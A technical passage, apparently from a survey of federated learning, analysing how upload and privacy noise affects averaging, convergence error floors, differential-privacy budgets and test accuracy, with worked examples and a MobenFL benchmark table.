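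The errors must also have mean zero. *How Much Regularization Survives Averaging?* (2026) notes that averaging weakens deliberate perturbations of client updates if they are independent with mean zero, but not if they shift the mean. Rounding can also shift the mean. A client that always rounds down to a grid of spacing $q$ makes each parameter too small by about $q/2$ on average. If all clients do this, the averaged parameters are too small by the same amount. Rounding to the nearest grid point avoids most of this bias.

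### Signal and noise

The noise vector left in the average has a typical length of $\bar\sigma\sqrt d$. Whether that is a lot depends on the length of the average update, $\bar\Delta=\sum_k w_k\Delta_k$. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\bar\Delta\|}{\bar\sigma\sqrt d}.$$

For the digit network with 1,663,370 parameters, $\sqrt d$ is about 1,290. With ten correct clients, the averaged noise has length 4.1, and the faulty client raises it to 13.5. If the average update has length 1, the ratio of update to noise falls from 0.25 to 0.07. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would give the same ratio, because the update and the noise would both be ten times as long.

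Ratios below 1 are common. *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (Luque, López and Sant, 2026) trained 2.69 million parameters of a speech-recognition model with about 94 clients per round, a clipping norm of 1 and central noise. The noise multiplier was 0.1, which is very low for privacy. Even so, the noise in the average had a scale of $0.1/94\approx0.0011$ and a length of about 1.75. The average update had a length of at most 1, so the ratio was at most 0.57.

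A single signal-to-noise ratio for the whole model can hide large differences between its parts. The speech model has an audio encoder and a language model. Luque and colleagues found that, in training without noise, the updates to individual weight matrices had lengths of about 0.1 to 0.2 in the language model and 0.01 to 0.02 in the encoder. The matrices are similar in size and the noise per parameter is the same in both parts, so the encoder's signal-to-noise ratio is about a tenth of the language model's.

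#### More parameters

Adding parameters lengthens the noise but not necessarily the update, especially when clients clip to a fixed length. With equal weights, Rangwala and colleagues estimate the ratio as

$$\mathrm{SNR}\approx\frac1z\sqrt{\frac{aK}{d}},$$

where $z$ is the noise multiplier of each client's local noise and $a$ measures how well the clipped updates agree in direction, with $a=1$ if they are identical. They had 96 clients. A convolutional network of about 500,000 parameters, trained from scratch, never got beyond chance accuracy at noise levels that gave useful privacy. They then froze a pretrained network and trained only a small final layer of 66 parameters, which raises $\sqrt{K/d}$ from 0.014 to 1.2. This model reached 85% of its noiseless accuracy on images. Using 258 parameters instead of 66 roughly halves the ratio, and it lowered accuracy by three to four percentage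 points when all clients used the same noise scale.

The relevant $d$ is the number of directions in which the model can move. In the experiments of *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy*, the parameters had to stay on a curved surface inside a larger space. The noise did more harm as the dimension of the surface grew, but the dimension of the surrounding space had no visible effect.

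#### More clients

Extra clients shrink the noise, but they can shrink the average update too. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, measured the angles between client updates in FedAvg and found them to be almost perpendicular on average. If $K$ updates all have length $L$ and the average cosine between two of them is $c$, their plain average has squared length

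$$\|\bar\Delta\|^2=L^2\left(\frac1K+\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)c\right).$$

When $c$ is much smaller than $1/K$, the length of the average update is about $L/\sqrt K$. Charles and colleagues trained a next-word model on forum posts and found that the average update's length followed this inverse square-root rule closely after the first few rounds. The noise shrinks at the same rate, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays near $L/(\sigma\sqrt d)$ however many clients take part. If the clipped updates in the speech experiment were perpendicular, their average would have a length of about 0.10, and the ratio would be 0.06 instead of 0.57.

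Extra clients still help. Most of each update is specific to the client that computed it, and this part averages out along with the noise. The part common to all clients keeps its length, so it grows as $\sqrt K$ relative to the noise. The ratio of total lengths doesn't reflect this improvement until the common part makes up most of the average update. With $c=0.01$, for instance, an average over ten clients has length $0.33L$ and one over a thousand has length $0.10L$, where the square-root rule alone would give $0.03L$.

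### The weights that leave the least noise

Suppose the server moves a small amount of weight $h$ from client $j$ to client $k$. The variance $\bar\sigma^2$ changes by about $2h(w_k\sigma_k^2-w_j\sigma_j^2)$. If the two products differ, moving weight in one direction or the other reduces the variance. At the minimum, then, $w_k\sigma_k^2$ must be the same for every client, so $w_k$ is proportional to $1/\sigma_k^2$. Making the weights add up to one gives

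$$w_k=\frac{1/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},\qquad \bar\sigma^2_{\min}=\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confirms that no other weights do better. For any weights that add up to one,

$$1=\Big(\sum_k w_k\sigma_k\cdot\frac1{\sigma_k}\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2\Big)\Big(\sum_k\frac1{\sigma_k^2}\Big).$$

Statisticians call $1/\sigma_k^2$ the precision of client $k$. Under inverse-variance weighting, the precision of the average is the sum of the clients' precisions, so even a very noisy client improves the average a little.

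In the ten-client example, each correct client has a precision of 10,000 and the faulty one has a precision of 100. The total is 90,100, which gives a variance of $1.110\times10^{-5}$. Dropping the faulty client leaves a total of 90,000 and a variance of $1.111\times10^{-5}$. Inverse-variance weighting nearly excludes the faulty client, giving it a weight of about 0.1%.

A smaller fault gives the client more to contribute. With a noise scale of 0.02, its precision is 2,500 and its weight 2.7%.

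| Weights | Variance if the faulty scale is 0.1 | Variance if the faulty scale is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $10.9\times10^{-5}$ | $1.30\times10^{-5}$ |
| Inverse-variance | $1.110\times10^{-5}$ | $1.08\times10^{-5}$ |
| Equal, faulty client dropped | $1.111\times10^{-5}$ | $1.11\times10^{-5}$ |

Keeping the client at low weight now reduces the variance by 2.7% compared with dropping it, which is still a small gain. In both cases, dropping it also gives a lower variance than equal weights. Dropping the client and using equal weights give the same variance when $(9+r)/100=1/9$, where $r$ is the faulty client's variance divided by a correct client's. That gives $r=19/9$, or a noise scale about 1.45 times the correct one. Below this noise scale, a server that can only drop the client or give it equal weight should keep it.

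The weights need not be exact. If the server mistakenly weighted clients by inverse standard deviation, $1/\sigma_k$, instead of inverse variance, $1/\sigma_k^2$, the variance with the faulty scale at 0.1 would be $1.21\times10^{-5}$, which is 9% above the minimum but still about a ninth of the variance with equal weights.

The variance of the averaged noise is the arithmetic mean of the clients' variances divided by $K$ under equal weights, and their harmonic mean divided by $K$ under inverse-variance weights. The two means are equal only when all the variances are equal, as Laveti, Sreevalsan-Nair and Srikanth (2026) also show in *FedGEM*. The possible gain from inverse-variance weighting therefore depends on how much the variances differ.

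Noise scales can differ widely when clients choose their own privacy settings. Malekmohammadi and colleagues calculated the variance left after the first round for 20 clients with similar amounts of data, using nine distributions of ε and random batch sizes. Weighting clients by dataset size, and so roughly equally, left about 5 to 230 times the minimum variance. Weighting them in proportion to ε left 3.5 to 13 times the minimum.

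When the clients' errors are correlated, the best weights are instead proportional to $C^{-1}\mathbf 1$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the errors and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026) points out that this is the formula for the investment portfolio with the least variance. Some weights can be negative, like short positions in a portfolio. For example, if all ten clients scale the same random draw, nine by 0.01 and the faulty one by 0.1, a total weight of $10/9$ on the correct clients and $-1/9$ on the faulty one cancels the noise completely.

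### The shared-target assumption

Inverse-variance weighting comes from problems such as combining several measurements of the strength of gravity, where every instrument measures the same number without bias but some are more precise than others. Changing the weights then changes only the error of the average. The corresponding assumption in federated averaging is that every client's noiseless update estimates the same quantity. Laveti and colleagues explicitly assume that each update equals the best global update on average and that the errors are independent between clients.

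The assumption is reasonable if the ten clients hold random shares of one dataset. Their noiseless updates still differ a little, because each client has a different sample. If this sampling error has variance $\tau_k^2$ per parameter, client $k$'s total error variance is $\tau_k^2+\sigma_k^2$, and the best weights are proportional to $1/(\tau_k^2+\sigma_k^2)$. For a single gradient step on the whole local dataset, $\tau_k^2$ is roughly proportional to $1/n_k$. Without added noise, the best weights are then proportional to $n_k$, as in FedAvg. When added noise of equal scale dominates, the best weights are equal, regardless of dataset size.

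Some methods combine the two rules. Ukaye and colleagues weight each parameter in proportion to $n_k/\sigma_k^2$, where $\sigma_k^2$ measures how much the parameter varied during local training. If $\sigma_k^2$ were the full error variance of the upload, the factor $n_k$ would only add noise to the average. With equal variances, the average over their five clients would again be as noisy as an equal-weight average over 2.3 clients. However, the factor keeps the weights closer to the data-size weights in the loss that FedAvg aims to minimise.

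The derivation also doesn't support scores that do not track the noise variance. FedGEM, the method of Laveti and colleagues, combines six measures of a client's quality and treats the result as a stand-in for $1/\sigma_k^2$. One of the six is higher for clients whose models moved far from the global model. Noise of scale 0.1 would move the digit network by about 129, compared with about 13 for a correct client, so if the server computed this measure from the noisy upload, the faulty client would rank first on it.

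When clients have different kinds of data, their updates would differ even without noise, so changing the weights changes what the model learns. If the faulty client were the only one with pictures of the digit 7, giving it a weight of 0.1% would nearly remove that digit from training.

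## How noise accumulates over rounds and limits convergence

The noise left in one round's average becomes part of the next global model, so every client starts the next round from a displaced point. Training corrects some of the displacement, but the new uploads add more noise. After enough rounds the two effects balance, and the model stops getting closer to its optimum.

### The error floor

The balance is easiest to calculate for one parameter and a quadratic loss that all clients share, $F(\theta)=\frac h2(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, with curvature $h$ and its minimum at $\theta^*$. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$, so $J$ local steps multiply it by $\rho=(1-\eta h)^J$. (This ρ has nothing to do with the correlation or the privacy measure that share the letter.) Averaging then adds noise $\xi^t$ of variance $v$, which is the $\bar\sigma^2$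 of a single round. The error $e^t=\theta^t-\theta^*$ follows

$$e^{t+1}=\rho e^t+\xi^t.$$

The new noise is independent of the old error, so in one round the mean squared error goes from $V$ to $\rho^2V+v$. It stops changing when $V=\rho^2V+v$, which gives the error floor

$$V_\infty=\frac{v}{1-\rho^2}.$$

For ρ = 0.9 the floor is 5.3$v$, and for ρ = 0.99 it is 50$v$. The slower the training, the more old noise is still around: at ρ = 0.99, noise that entered 34 rounds ago still contributes half of its variance. From a starting error $e^0$, the full course is

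$$V_t=V_\infty+\rho^{2t}\big((e^0)^2-V_\infty\big).$$

The starting point's influence falls below 1% after 22 rounds at ρ = 0.9 and after 230 rounds at ρ = 0.99, and further rounds change almost nothing.

The average of the ten clients in the previous section has noise of variance $10^{-5}$, or scale 0.0032. With ρ = 0.99, the error in each parameter settles at a scale of 0.022, seven times the noise of one round. One faulty client with ten times the correct noise scale raises the error's scale to 0.074, and inverse-variance weighting reduces it to 0.024. Because the floor is proportional to $v$, weights that divide the variance of one round by ten also divide the floor by ten.

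In a flat direction, where $h=0$ and $\rho=1$, the error follows a random walk. Its variance is $tv$ after $t$ rounds and never settles at a floor. This doesn't increase the loss as long as the direction stays flat, which is guaranteed for a quadratic loss but not for a neural network.

### Why a smaller learning rate does not reduce upload noise

When a client adds noise $b$ to the gradient $g$, each step moves its parameters by $-\eta(g+b)$, so the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks the noise along with the gradient. At $\eta = 0.01$, noise of scale 1 moves a parameter by only about 0.01 per step. If the client instead adds noise after training, the learning rate does not shrink it, and it reaches the server at full size.

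The two kinds of noise therefore respond to the learning rate in opposite ways. Suppose $r$ clients take one gradient step per round. Each adds either upload noise of variance $\sigma^2$ or gradient noise of variance $s^2$. For ηh well below 1, the excess loss at the floor is, in each curved direction,

$$\text{upload noise: }\frac{\sigma^2}{4\eta r},\qquad\text{gradient noise: }\frac{\eta s^2}{4r}.$$

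Cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers the second figure tenfold and raises the first tenfold, because training then corrects errors ten times more slowly while upload noise arrives at the same rate. (The curvature drops out. Errors build up further in a flatter direction, but each error costs less there.)

A decaying learning rate, the usual remedy for noisy gradients, therefore makes the error worse in the long run. With η = $c/t$ and upload noise of constant variance $v$, the mean squared error eventually grows in proportion to the number of rounds $t$, as $vt/(1+2ch)$.

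For noise inside the steps, Hu, Guo and Gong (2020), in *Concentrated Differentially Private and Utility Preserving Federated Learning*, prove a bound that does not need a quadratic or even a convex loss. It limits the average squared length of the gradient during training, and the noise enters it through two terms:

$$\frac{\eta Lds^2}{2r}+(J-1)(2J-1)\frac{\eta^2L^2ds^2(r+1)}{3r}.$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change between points. Both terms vanish as the learning rate goes to zero. The first also falls with the number of participating clients. The second grows roughly with the square of the number of local steps, and extra clients hardly reduce it. Between two averages, each client drifts on its own noise and computes its gradients at points shifted by that noise. For a quadratic loss, these gradient errors average out like the noise itself and the floor does not depend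 on $J$, but for a general loss the errors may not average out.

Hu and colleagues tested this on census records, training models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They spread the data over 16 clients and used ten per round. With more local steps, the loss of a logistic regression fell faster at first but settled at a higher level. In the noisiest setting, with $s=0.001$ and 40 local steps, the loss fell to 7 by about round 40 and then rose again. Even that lowest loss was poor, since a model that assigns everyone a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

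With constant noise, a rise like this can happen only in a model with more than one direction, because the expected error in any single direction moves steadily towards its floor. The steep directions improve within the first few rounds and bring the loss down, while flat ones that started close to their optimum slowly accumulate noise. Hu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that further training adds noise to a model that has already converged.

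### A fixed privacy budget and the best number of rounds

So far the noise scale has been constant, and running too many rounds has only wasted time. But a client with a fixed total ε has to add more noise per round if it plans more rounds, so planning too many lowers the model's accuracy.

Wei and colleagues were among the first to put this into a formula. They call their private version of FedAvg NbAFL, for "noising before model aggregation". After $T$ rounds, they bound the expected gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss by

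$$P^T\Theta+\left(\frac{\kappa_1T}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\kappa_0T^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\left(1-P^T\right).$$

Θ is the initial gap. A round without noise multiplies the gap by at most $P$, which is below 1 for suitable training settings, so the first term is what remains of the initial gap. In the second term, $T/\varepsilon$ is proportional to the noise scale in each round, so the $\kappa_1$ part grows with the noise scale and the $\kappa_0$ part grows with the noise variance. The factor $1-P^T$ describes how the noise builds up towards its floor, as $1-\rho^{2t}$ does in the quadratic case. Both $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ are smaller when there are more clients and when the smallest client has more data.

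As $T$ grows, the first term shrinks geometrically and the second eventually grows as $T^2$, so their sum has a minimum. With $\Theta=1$, $P=0.9$, $\kappa_1=0$ and $\kappa_0/\varepsilon^2=10^{-4}$, the sum is smallest at 28 rounds.

| Rounds | Remaining initial error | Noise term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.007 | 0.355 |
| 28 | 0.052 | 0.074 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.249 | 0.254 |
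| 100 | 0.00003 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After 100 rounds the bound is back where it started.

The steep rise comes from the privacy accounting. Wei and colleagues add up the ε of every round, so the noise scale grows as $T$ and the variance as $T^2$. With the square-root rule for Gaussian noise, the variance grows only as $T$. Replacing $T^2$ by $T$ in the example moves the best number of rounds from 28 to 66 and lowers the bound at that optimum from 0.127 to 0.0075. Training past the optimum still raises the bound, but much less.

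Even in NbAFL, the noise does not always grow with $T$. Each client sets its noise according to $L$, the number of its uploads that an eavesdropper may see. The server adds more noise before broadcasting only if $T$ exceeds $L\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of clients. With 50 clients and one exposed upload each, the server adds noise once $T$ reaches 8. If someone sees every upload, as an untrusted server does, then $L=T$ and the clients' noise grows linearly with $T$.

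The constants are less reliable than the shape because they assume a sensitivity of $2C/n_k$, where $C$ is the clipping limit on the parameters. This sensitivity holds for an average over records but not in general for a trained model. For example, let each record $x_j$ contribute the convex loss $|\theta-x_j|$, so that the best $\theta$ is the median. If 50 records are 0 and 51 are 1, the median is 1. Changing one record from 1 to 0 moves the median to 0 but moves the average by only about 0.01. When the loss is strongly convex, a bound proportional to $1/n_k$ does hold, but its constant depends on the curvature and the size of the gradients, not on $C$. If the true sensitivity were $2C$, a client with 1,000 records would need 1,000 times as much noise, and $\kappa_0$ would be a million times larger.

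The proof also miscalculates the expected squared length of the noise vector, which should be the variance per parameter times the number of parameters, not the number of clients. The experiments used a network with about 203,500 parameters and 50 clients, so $\kappa_0$ is about 4,000 times too small. As printed, the bound does not get worse for larger models. The $\kappa_1$ term is probably unnecessary. It comes from bounding the product of noise and gradient by their lengths, but the noise has mean zero and is independent of the gradient, so that product is zero on average.

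Wei and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, mostly with 50 clients, 25 rounds and δ = 0.01. The loss was lower for larger ε and for more clients. When they increased the number of rounds at ε = 60 and ε = 80, the loss first fell and then rose, as the bound predicts.

These runs support the trade-off, but not at a useful level of privacy. They used ε from 50 to 100, but Wei and colleagues state the noise formula only for ε below 1. For one exposed upload at ε = 50 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a noise multiplier of 0.062. With that multiplier, the exact relation for Gaussian noise gives a δ of almost 1, which is no privacy guarantee. Roughly doubling the noise would make the stated ε and δ valid, but they would still allow the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

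The formulas here are from the 2019 preprint. Wei and colleagues published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2020.

### How quiet a noisy channel has to be

Designers of a radio link can control how the noise changes over time by using more power in some rounds than in others. Wei and Shen derive sufficient conditions for keeping the convergence rate of noiseless FedAvg. They assume strongly convex losses and a learning rate that falls as $1/t$. Under these assumptions, the mean squared distance to the optimum falls as $1/T$ when there is no channel noise.

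If clients send whole models, the rate survives when the signal-to-noise ratio, here a ratio of powers, grows as $t^2$. In print the condition on the upload noise is a long expression, but when every client takes part it comes down to

$$\bar\sigma_t\le\eta_{t-1}.$$

The noise scale in the average must be no larger than the previous round's learning rate. Upload noise of that size does about as much damage as gradient noise of scale 1, which a decaying learning rate can compensate for. When the learning rate falls to a tenth of its initial value, the noise scale must also fall to a tenth, and the signal-to-noise ratio must be a hundred times as high.

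The quadratic model gives the same law. Suppose the learning rate is $c/t$ and the mean squared error is to fall as $A/t$. In round $t$, training removes about $2chA/t^2$ of the error, but the error only has to fall by $A/t^2$. Noise can add back the difference, $(2ch-1)A/t^2$, so its variance has to fall as $1/t^2$.

This does not have to use more energy in total. Wei and Shen keep the total fixed and make the power in round $t$ proportional to $t^2$. Over 100 rounds, the second half of training then gets 87% of the energy, and the last round gets about 3% instead of the 1% it would get under constant power. The $t^2$ law is sufficient, but the proof does not show that it is necessary. Wei and Shen do report that schedules that increased power more slowly gave worse results in their experiments.

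If clients send the differences between their trained models and the ones they received, a constant signal-to-noise ratio on the upload is enough. The differences shrink along with the learning rate. The transmitter amplifies each difference to full power and the receiver scales it back down, so the noise shrinks with it. The constant may even be low, because a signal-to-noise ratio of ν adds a term proportional to $1/\nu$ to the bound but leaves the $1/T$ rate intact. The broadcast still needs the $t^2$ schedule, because a client that sat out the previous round has no recent model to add a difference to.

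*Improved Convergence Analysis and SNR Control Strategies for Federated Learning* drops the convexity assumption and derives milder requirements. With a constant learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, it finds that broadcast noise leaves a floor that does not shrink with $T$, while the effect of upload noise fades as $1/\sqrt T$. By its analysis, it is enough for upload noise power to fall as $1/\sqrt t$ and broadcast noise power as $1/t$.

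The result for uploads does not match the algorithm it is meant to describe. In the algorithm, the server adds the upload noise to the parameters at full size, but the proof multiplies the noise by the learning rate, as if it had been added inside a gradient step. If the noise is added at full size and the proof is otherwise unchanged, the resulting term grows as $\sqrt T$ instead of falling as $1/\sqrt T$. As with the quadratic loss above, this happens because more planned rounds mean a smaller learning rate, which corrects the noise more slowly. To keep the noiseless rate, the power of the upload noise would have to fall as $1/t$, in step with the square of the learning rate. This is Wei and Shen's rule applied to a different learning rate.

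The claim that broadcast noise does more harm than upload noise is therefore doubtful for noise on raw parameters. In the experiments, with noise of scale 0.2 on either link, broadcast noise did hurt training more on three image datasets, and it made a linear regression model diverge. But linear regression has a quadratic loss, so the effect of noise under the algorithm as written is easy to calculate. Clients send differences from the model they received, so broadcast noise reaches the average only through the gradients. With the paper's learning rate of 0.0035, five local steps and a curvature of at most 1, less than 2% of the broadcast noise reaches the average, compared with all of the upload noise. The experiments may differ from this calculation because they scaled the upload noise by the learning rate, as the proof does.

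### Whether privacy noise can shrink with the updates

A client that adds noise for privacy can't improve its signal-to-noise ratio by amplifying its update first, because doubling the update also doubles the sensitivity and therefore the noise it needs. With a fixed clipping norm $S$ and noise multiplier $z$, the noise scale stays at $zS$ in every round, even as the updates get shorter. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as training converges, even if clients send differences instead of models. The client also can't match the noise to the length of its own update, because that length depends on its data.

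The server can lower the clipping norm on a schedule it announces in advance. If no gradient is longer than $H$, then $J$ local steps with learning rate $\eta_t$ produce an update of length at most $\eta_tJH$. Setting $S_t=\eta_tJH$ therefore clips nothing, and the noise scale $zS_t$ falls with the learning rate. The privacy loss of a round depends only on $z$, so lowering the clipping norm reduces the noise without increasing the privacy loss. Under Wei and Shen's assumptions, with a constant $z$, this would restore the $1/T$ rate.

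A fixed total privacy budget removes that gain. By the square-root rule, $z^2$ must be proportional to the planned number of rounds $T$. The noise then contributes an error proportional to $T\times1/T$, which is a constant. With a well-chosen schedule, extra rounds do no harm, but they can't reduce the error below a level that the budget sets.

Client updates may not shrink as the schedule assumes. The clipping norm has to fit the individual updates, which can stay large even when their average is close to zero. Even at the best global model, clients with different data produce updates that point in different directions. These updates will shrink only if the learning rate falls or clients take fewer local steps.

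### Local steps and partial participation

When the noise is added to the finished upload, more local training per round lowers the floor in the quadratic model, because training makes more progress for each addition of noise. With ηh = 0.01, one step per round gives a floor of 50$v$, ten steps give 5.5$v$ and a hundred steps give 1.2$v$. The floor can't fall below $v$, since the last round's noise always remains in full.

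Three things limit this gain. Clients with different data drift towards their own optima during long local training, and the corresponding term in Wei and Shen's bound grows with the square of the number of local steps. Clipping caps the length of an update, so once updates reach the clipping norm, further local steps don't increase progress per round. When noise is added within the gradient steps, every extra step adds more of it, as in Hu and colleagues' results, where more local steps led to higher plateaus.

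Partial participation raises the noise in the average. If only $r$ of $K$ clients take part in each round, each with noise scale σ, then $v=\sigma^2/r$, so choosing 10 clients out of 100 makes the floor ten times as high. Wei and Shen's condition then allows each of the 10 clients only a tenth of the noise variance it would allow if all 100 took part. Their bound also gains a term for sampling error, because a random group of clients does not represent all the data exactly.

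For privacy noise the comparison is different, because a client that takes part less often can add less noise each time. If each client participates in a fraction $q$ of $T$ rounds, the square-root rule makes $\sigma^2$ proportional to $qT$. The average is over $qK$ clients, so

$$v\propto\frac{qT}{qK}=\frac TK,$$

and $q$ cancels. Against a server that sees every upload, the participation rate then has no effect on the noise in the average. If clients add up their ε values instead, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $(qT)^2$ and $v$ to $qT^2/K$, which makes low participation look better than it is.

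In experiments with 50 clients, Wei and colleagues measured the lowest loss when the server selected an intermediate number of clients in each round. They explain that random selection lets the server add less of its own noise to protect against outsiders, but a very small group averages out too little of the clients' noise.

When noise scales differ between clients, the server's choice of clients also matters. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) analyzes the convergence of DP-FedAvg for strongly convex and non-convex losses, and bases a privacy-aware client selection method on that analysis.

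### The statistical limits of private federated learning

The bounds above apply to particular algorithms, while *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* examines how well any algorithm could do if every client must protect its records from the server.

The paper measures privacy by a number μ. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. For $T$ Gaussian releases with noise multiplier $z$, μ is $\sqrt T/z$, so it grows with the square root of the number of releases. At δ = $10^{-5}$, μ = 2 corresponds to an ε of about 10, and μ = 6 to about 43.

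Suppose $K$ clients share $n$ records equally and the model has $d$ parameters. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable mean squared error is

$$\frac dn+\frac{Kd^2}{\mu^2n^2}.$$

The first term is the ordinary error from having a limited sample, and the second is the error added by protecting privacy. The second term is larger if $d$ exceeds $\mu^2$ times the number of records per client. A client with $n_k$ records contributes only as much as $\min(n_k,\,n_k^2\mu^2/d)$ records would without privacy. With μ = 1, a client with 400 records counts fully towards a model of up to about 400 parameters, but counts as only about 16 records towards a model of 10,000 parameters.

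The factor $K$ arises because the clients do not trust the server. Spreading the same records over twice as many clients leaves the first term unchanged but doubles the second, because each client holds fewer records and must add more noise to hide each one. The proof of the lower limit assumes that clients use fresh records in every round, but the algorithms in the paper reuse records across rounds. All the theorems require a strongly convex loss, so they do not cover neural networks.

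To come close to the limit when clients differ in size, the server should weight each client by the inverse of the sum of its sampling and noise variances, as in the shared-target case of the previous section. The noise scale here is inversely proportional to $n_k$, because one record has less influence on the update from a larger dataset. So when privacy noise dominates, the best weights are proportional to $n_k^2$, and FedAvg's usual weights are too small for large clients.

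The number of rounds affects the bound much as it does in NbAFL, but less strongly. For private FedSGD, one term of the bound shrinks geometrically with the number of gradient iterations and another grows linearly, so the best number of iterations grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. FedAvg communicates less but has a bias of its own, which adds a term of order $K^2d^2/n^2$. For a small fixed $d$, this term becomes important once the number of clients $K$ exceeds about $\sqrt n$, or roughly 140 clients for $n = 20{,}000$ records. To remove most of the bias, the paper proposes following one round of FedAvg with a single Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. If the number of clients is not too large, the resulting privacy error does not depend on the number of earlier local iterations.

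Simulations with logistic regression, where the true parameters are known, show the predicted rise in error. For small numbers of iterations, the error fell with more training, and the curve for μ = 2 stayed close to those for μ = 6 and for no privacy. Beyond about 100 iterations, the μ = 2 curve rose sharply above the other two. An ε of about 10 is weak protection, and with a smaller ε the noise would outweigh the gains from further training sooner.

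Another simulation divided 20,000 records among a growing number of clients. FedAvg's error rose steeply as each client's share shrank, while the errors of FedSGD and the version with a Newton step stayed fairly stable.

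## How test accuracy falls as the noise scale rises

The error floor measures how far noise keeps the parameters from their optimum. For a classifier, people usually care more about test accuracy, the share of unseen examples it labels correctly. As the noise scale rises, accuracy typically barely changes at first, then falls steeply over a fairly narrow range and levels off near the score of a model that ignores its input.

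### How noise raises the loss

Take a trained model with parameters θ and add Gaussian noise ε of scale σ to every parameter. To second order, the loss becomes

$$F(\theta+\varepsilon)\approx F(\theta)+\nabla F(\theta)^\top\varepsilon+\tfrac12\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon,$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the loss. The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, only the diagonal of $H$ survives the averaging, because the errors in different parameters are independent. The expected loss is therefore

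$$\mathbb E\,F(\theta+\varepsilon)\approx F(\theta)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If the trace is 100, noise of scale 0.01 adds 0.005 to the loss and noise of scale 0.1 adds 0.5, though the approximation may already be poor at the larger scale.

The σ in this formula is the scale of all the noise accumulated in the model being tested. After many rounds, this noise can be several times the noise from a single round, and it differs between directions. If direction $i$ has curvature $h_i$ and accumulated noise variance $V_i$, the loss rises by about $\frac12\sum_i h_iV_i$.

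A noisy training step can still lower the loss if the useful part of the step gains more than the noise costs. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) derives a critical noise level below which a client's loss probably still falls, to first order. Suppose the global step is $-\eta(G+\varepsilon)$ and the client's own gradient is $g$. Its loss then changes by about $-\eta(g^\top G+g^\top\varepsilon)$, and the noise part has standard deviation $\eta\sigma\|g\|$. The loss falls with a probability of at least 95% if

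$$\sigma\le\frac{g^\top G}{1.64\,\|g\|}.$$

A client whose gradient agrees with the average gradient tolerates more noise. But a first-order threshold ignores curvature, so it is too high for a large model. If both gradients have length 1 and point the same way, the threshold is σ = 0.61. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a Hessian trace of 100, the step lowers the loss by 0.1 and noise at the threshold raises it by about 0.19 on average, a net increase of about 0.09.

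### Why accuracy holds and then drops

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. For a correctly classified image, the margin $m$ is the correct class's lead over the runner-up. Small parameter noise shifts the margin by about $\nabla m^\top\varepsilon$, where the gradient is taken over the parameters. This shift is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\|\nabla m\|$, and the prediction changes if it wipes out the lead. The probability of that is

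$$P(\text{flip})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac r\sigma\right),\qquad r=\frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|},$$

where $r$ is roughly the shortest distance the parameters would have to move to change the prediction.

At σ = $r/3$ the prediction flips 0.1% of the time, at $r/2$ 2.3%, at $r$ 16% and at $2r$ 31%. Most of the increase therefore happens within a sixfold range of noise scales. A real test set contains images with many different values of $r$, so its accuracy falls more gradually. The first images to be misclassified are those the model only just got right, and the noise also corrects some wrong predictions by chance, which offsets part of the early drop in accuracy. Accuracy is therefore nearly flat at low noise, while the model's loss grows with σ² from the start.

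At high noise, the model's scores hardly depend on the image. The model can still learn from client updates which class is most common, because that only requires adjusting a few parameters in the last layer. Its accuracy then approaches the largest class's share of the test set. If the noise prevents even that and the model favours a random class, its accuracy averages one divided by the number of classes. This can be far lower than the largest class's share when class sizes are uneven.

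### The MobenFL medical benchmark

In *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images*, Mao, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced MobenFL, which compares 20 federated algorithms on 22 medical datasets. They tested 11 of the algorithms with noise on two datasets: HAM10000, with 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, and OrganMNIST, with about 58,800 CT slices showing 11 abdominal organs. Five clients trained ResNet18, a standard image network, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Training stopped when it no longer improved. Without noise, FedAvg took 147 rounds on HAM10000 and 110 on OrganMNIST.

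Each client uploaded $w'=w+\epsilon\cdot\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$. Mao and colleagues describe this as differential privacy and ε as the privacy setting, but ε multiplies the noise, so a larger value means more noise. They describe no clipping, so the noise gives no (ε, δ) guarantee. They do not report σ. The table lists their ε as the noise factor and test accuracy in percent.

| Method | HAM10000, no noise | Factor 0.01 | Factor 0.1 | OrganMNIST, no noise | Factor 0.01 | Factor 0.1 |
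|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.55 | 77.55 | 66.75 | 82.00 | 80.29 | 63.23 |
| TurboSVM | 76.35 | 76.70 | 66.95 | 81.55 | 80.33 | 63.54 |
| HarmoFL | 79.45 | 78.15 | 65.60 | 80.88 | 82.25 | 64.75 |
| FedAu | 75.15 | 75.75 | 65.20 | 81.68 | 80.34 | 63.61 |
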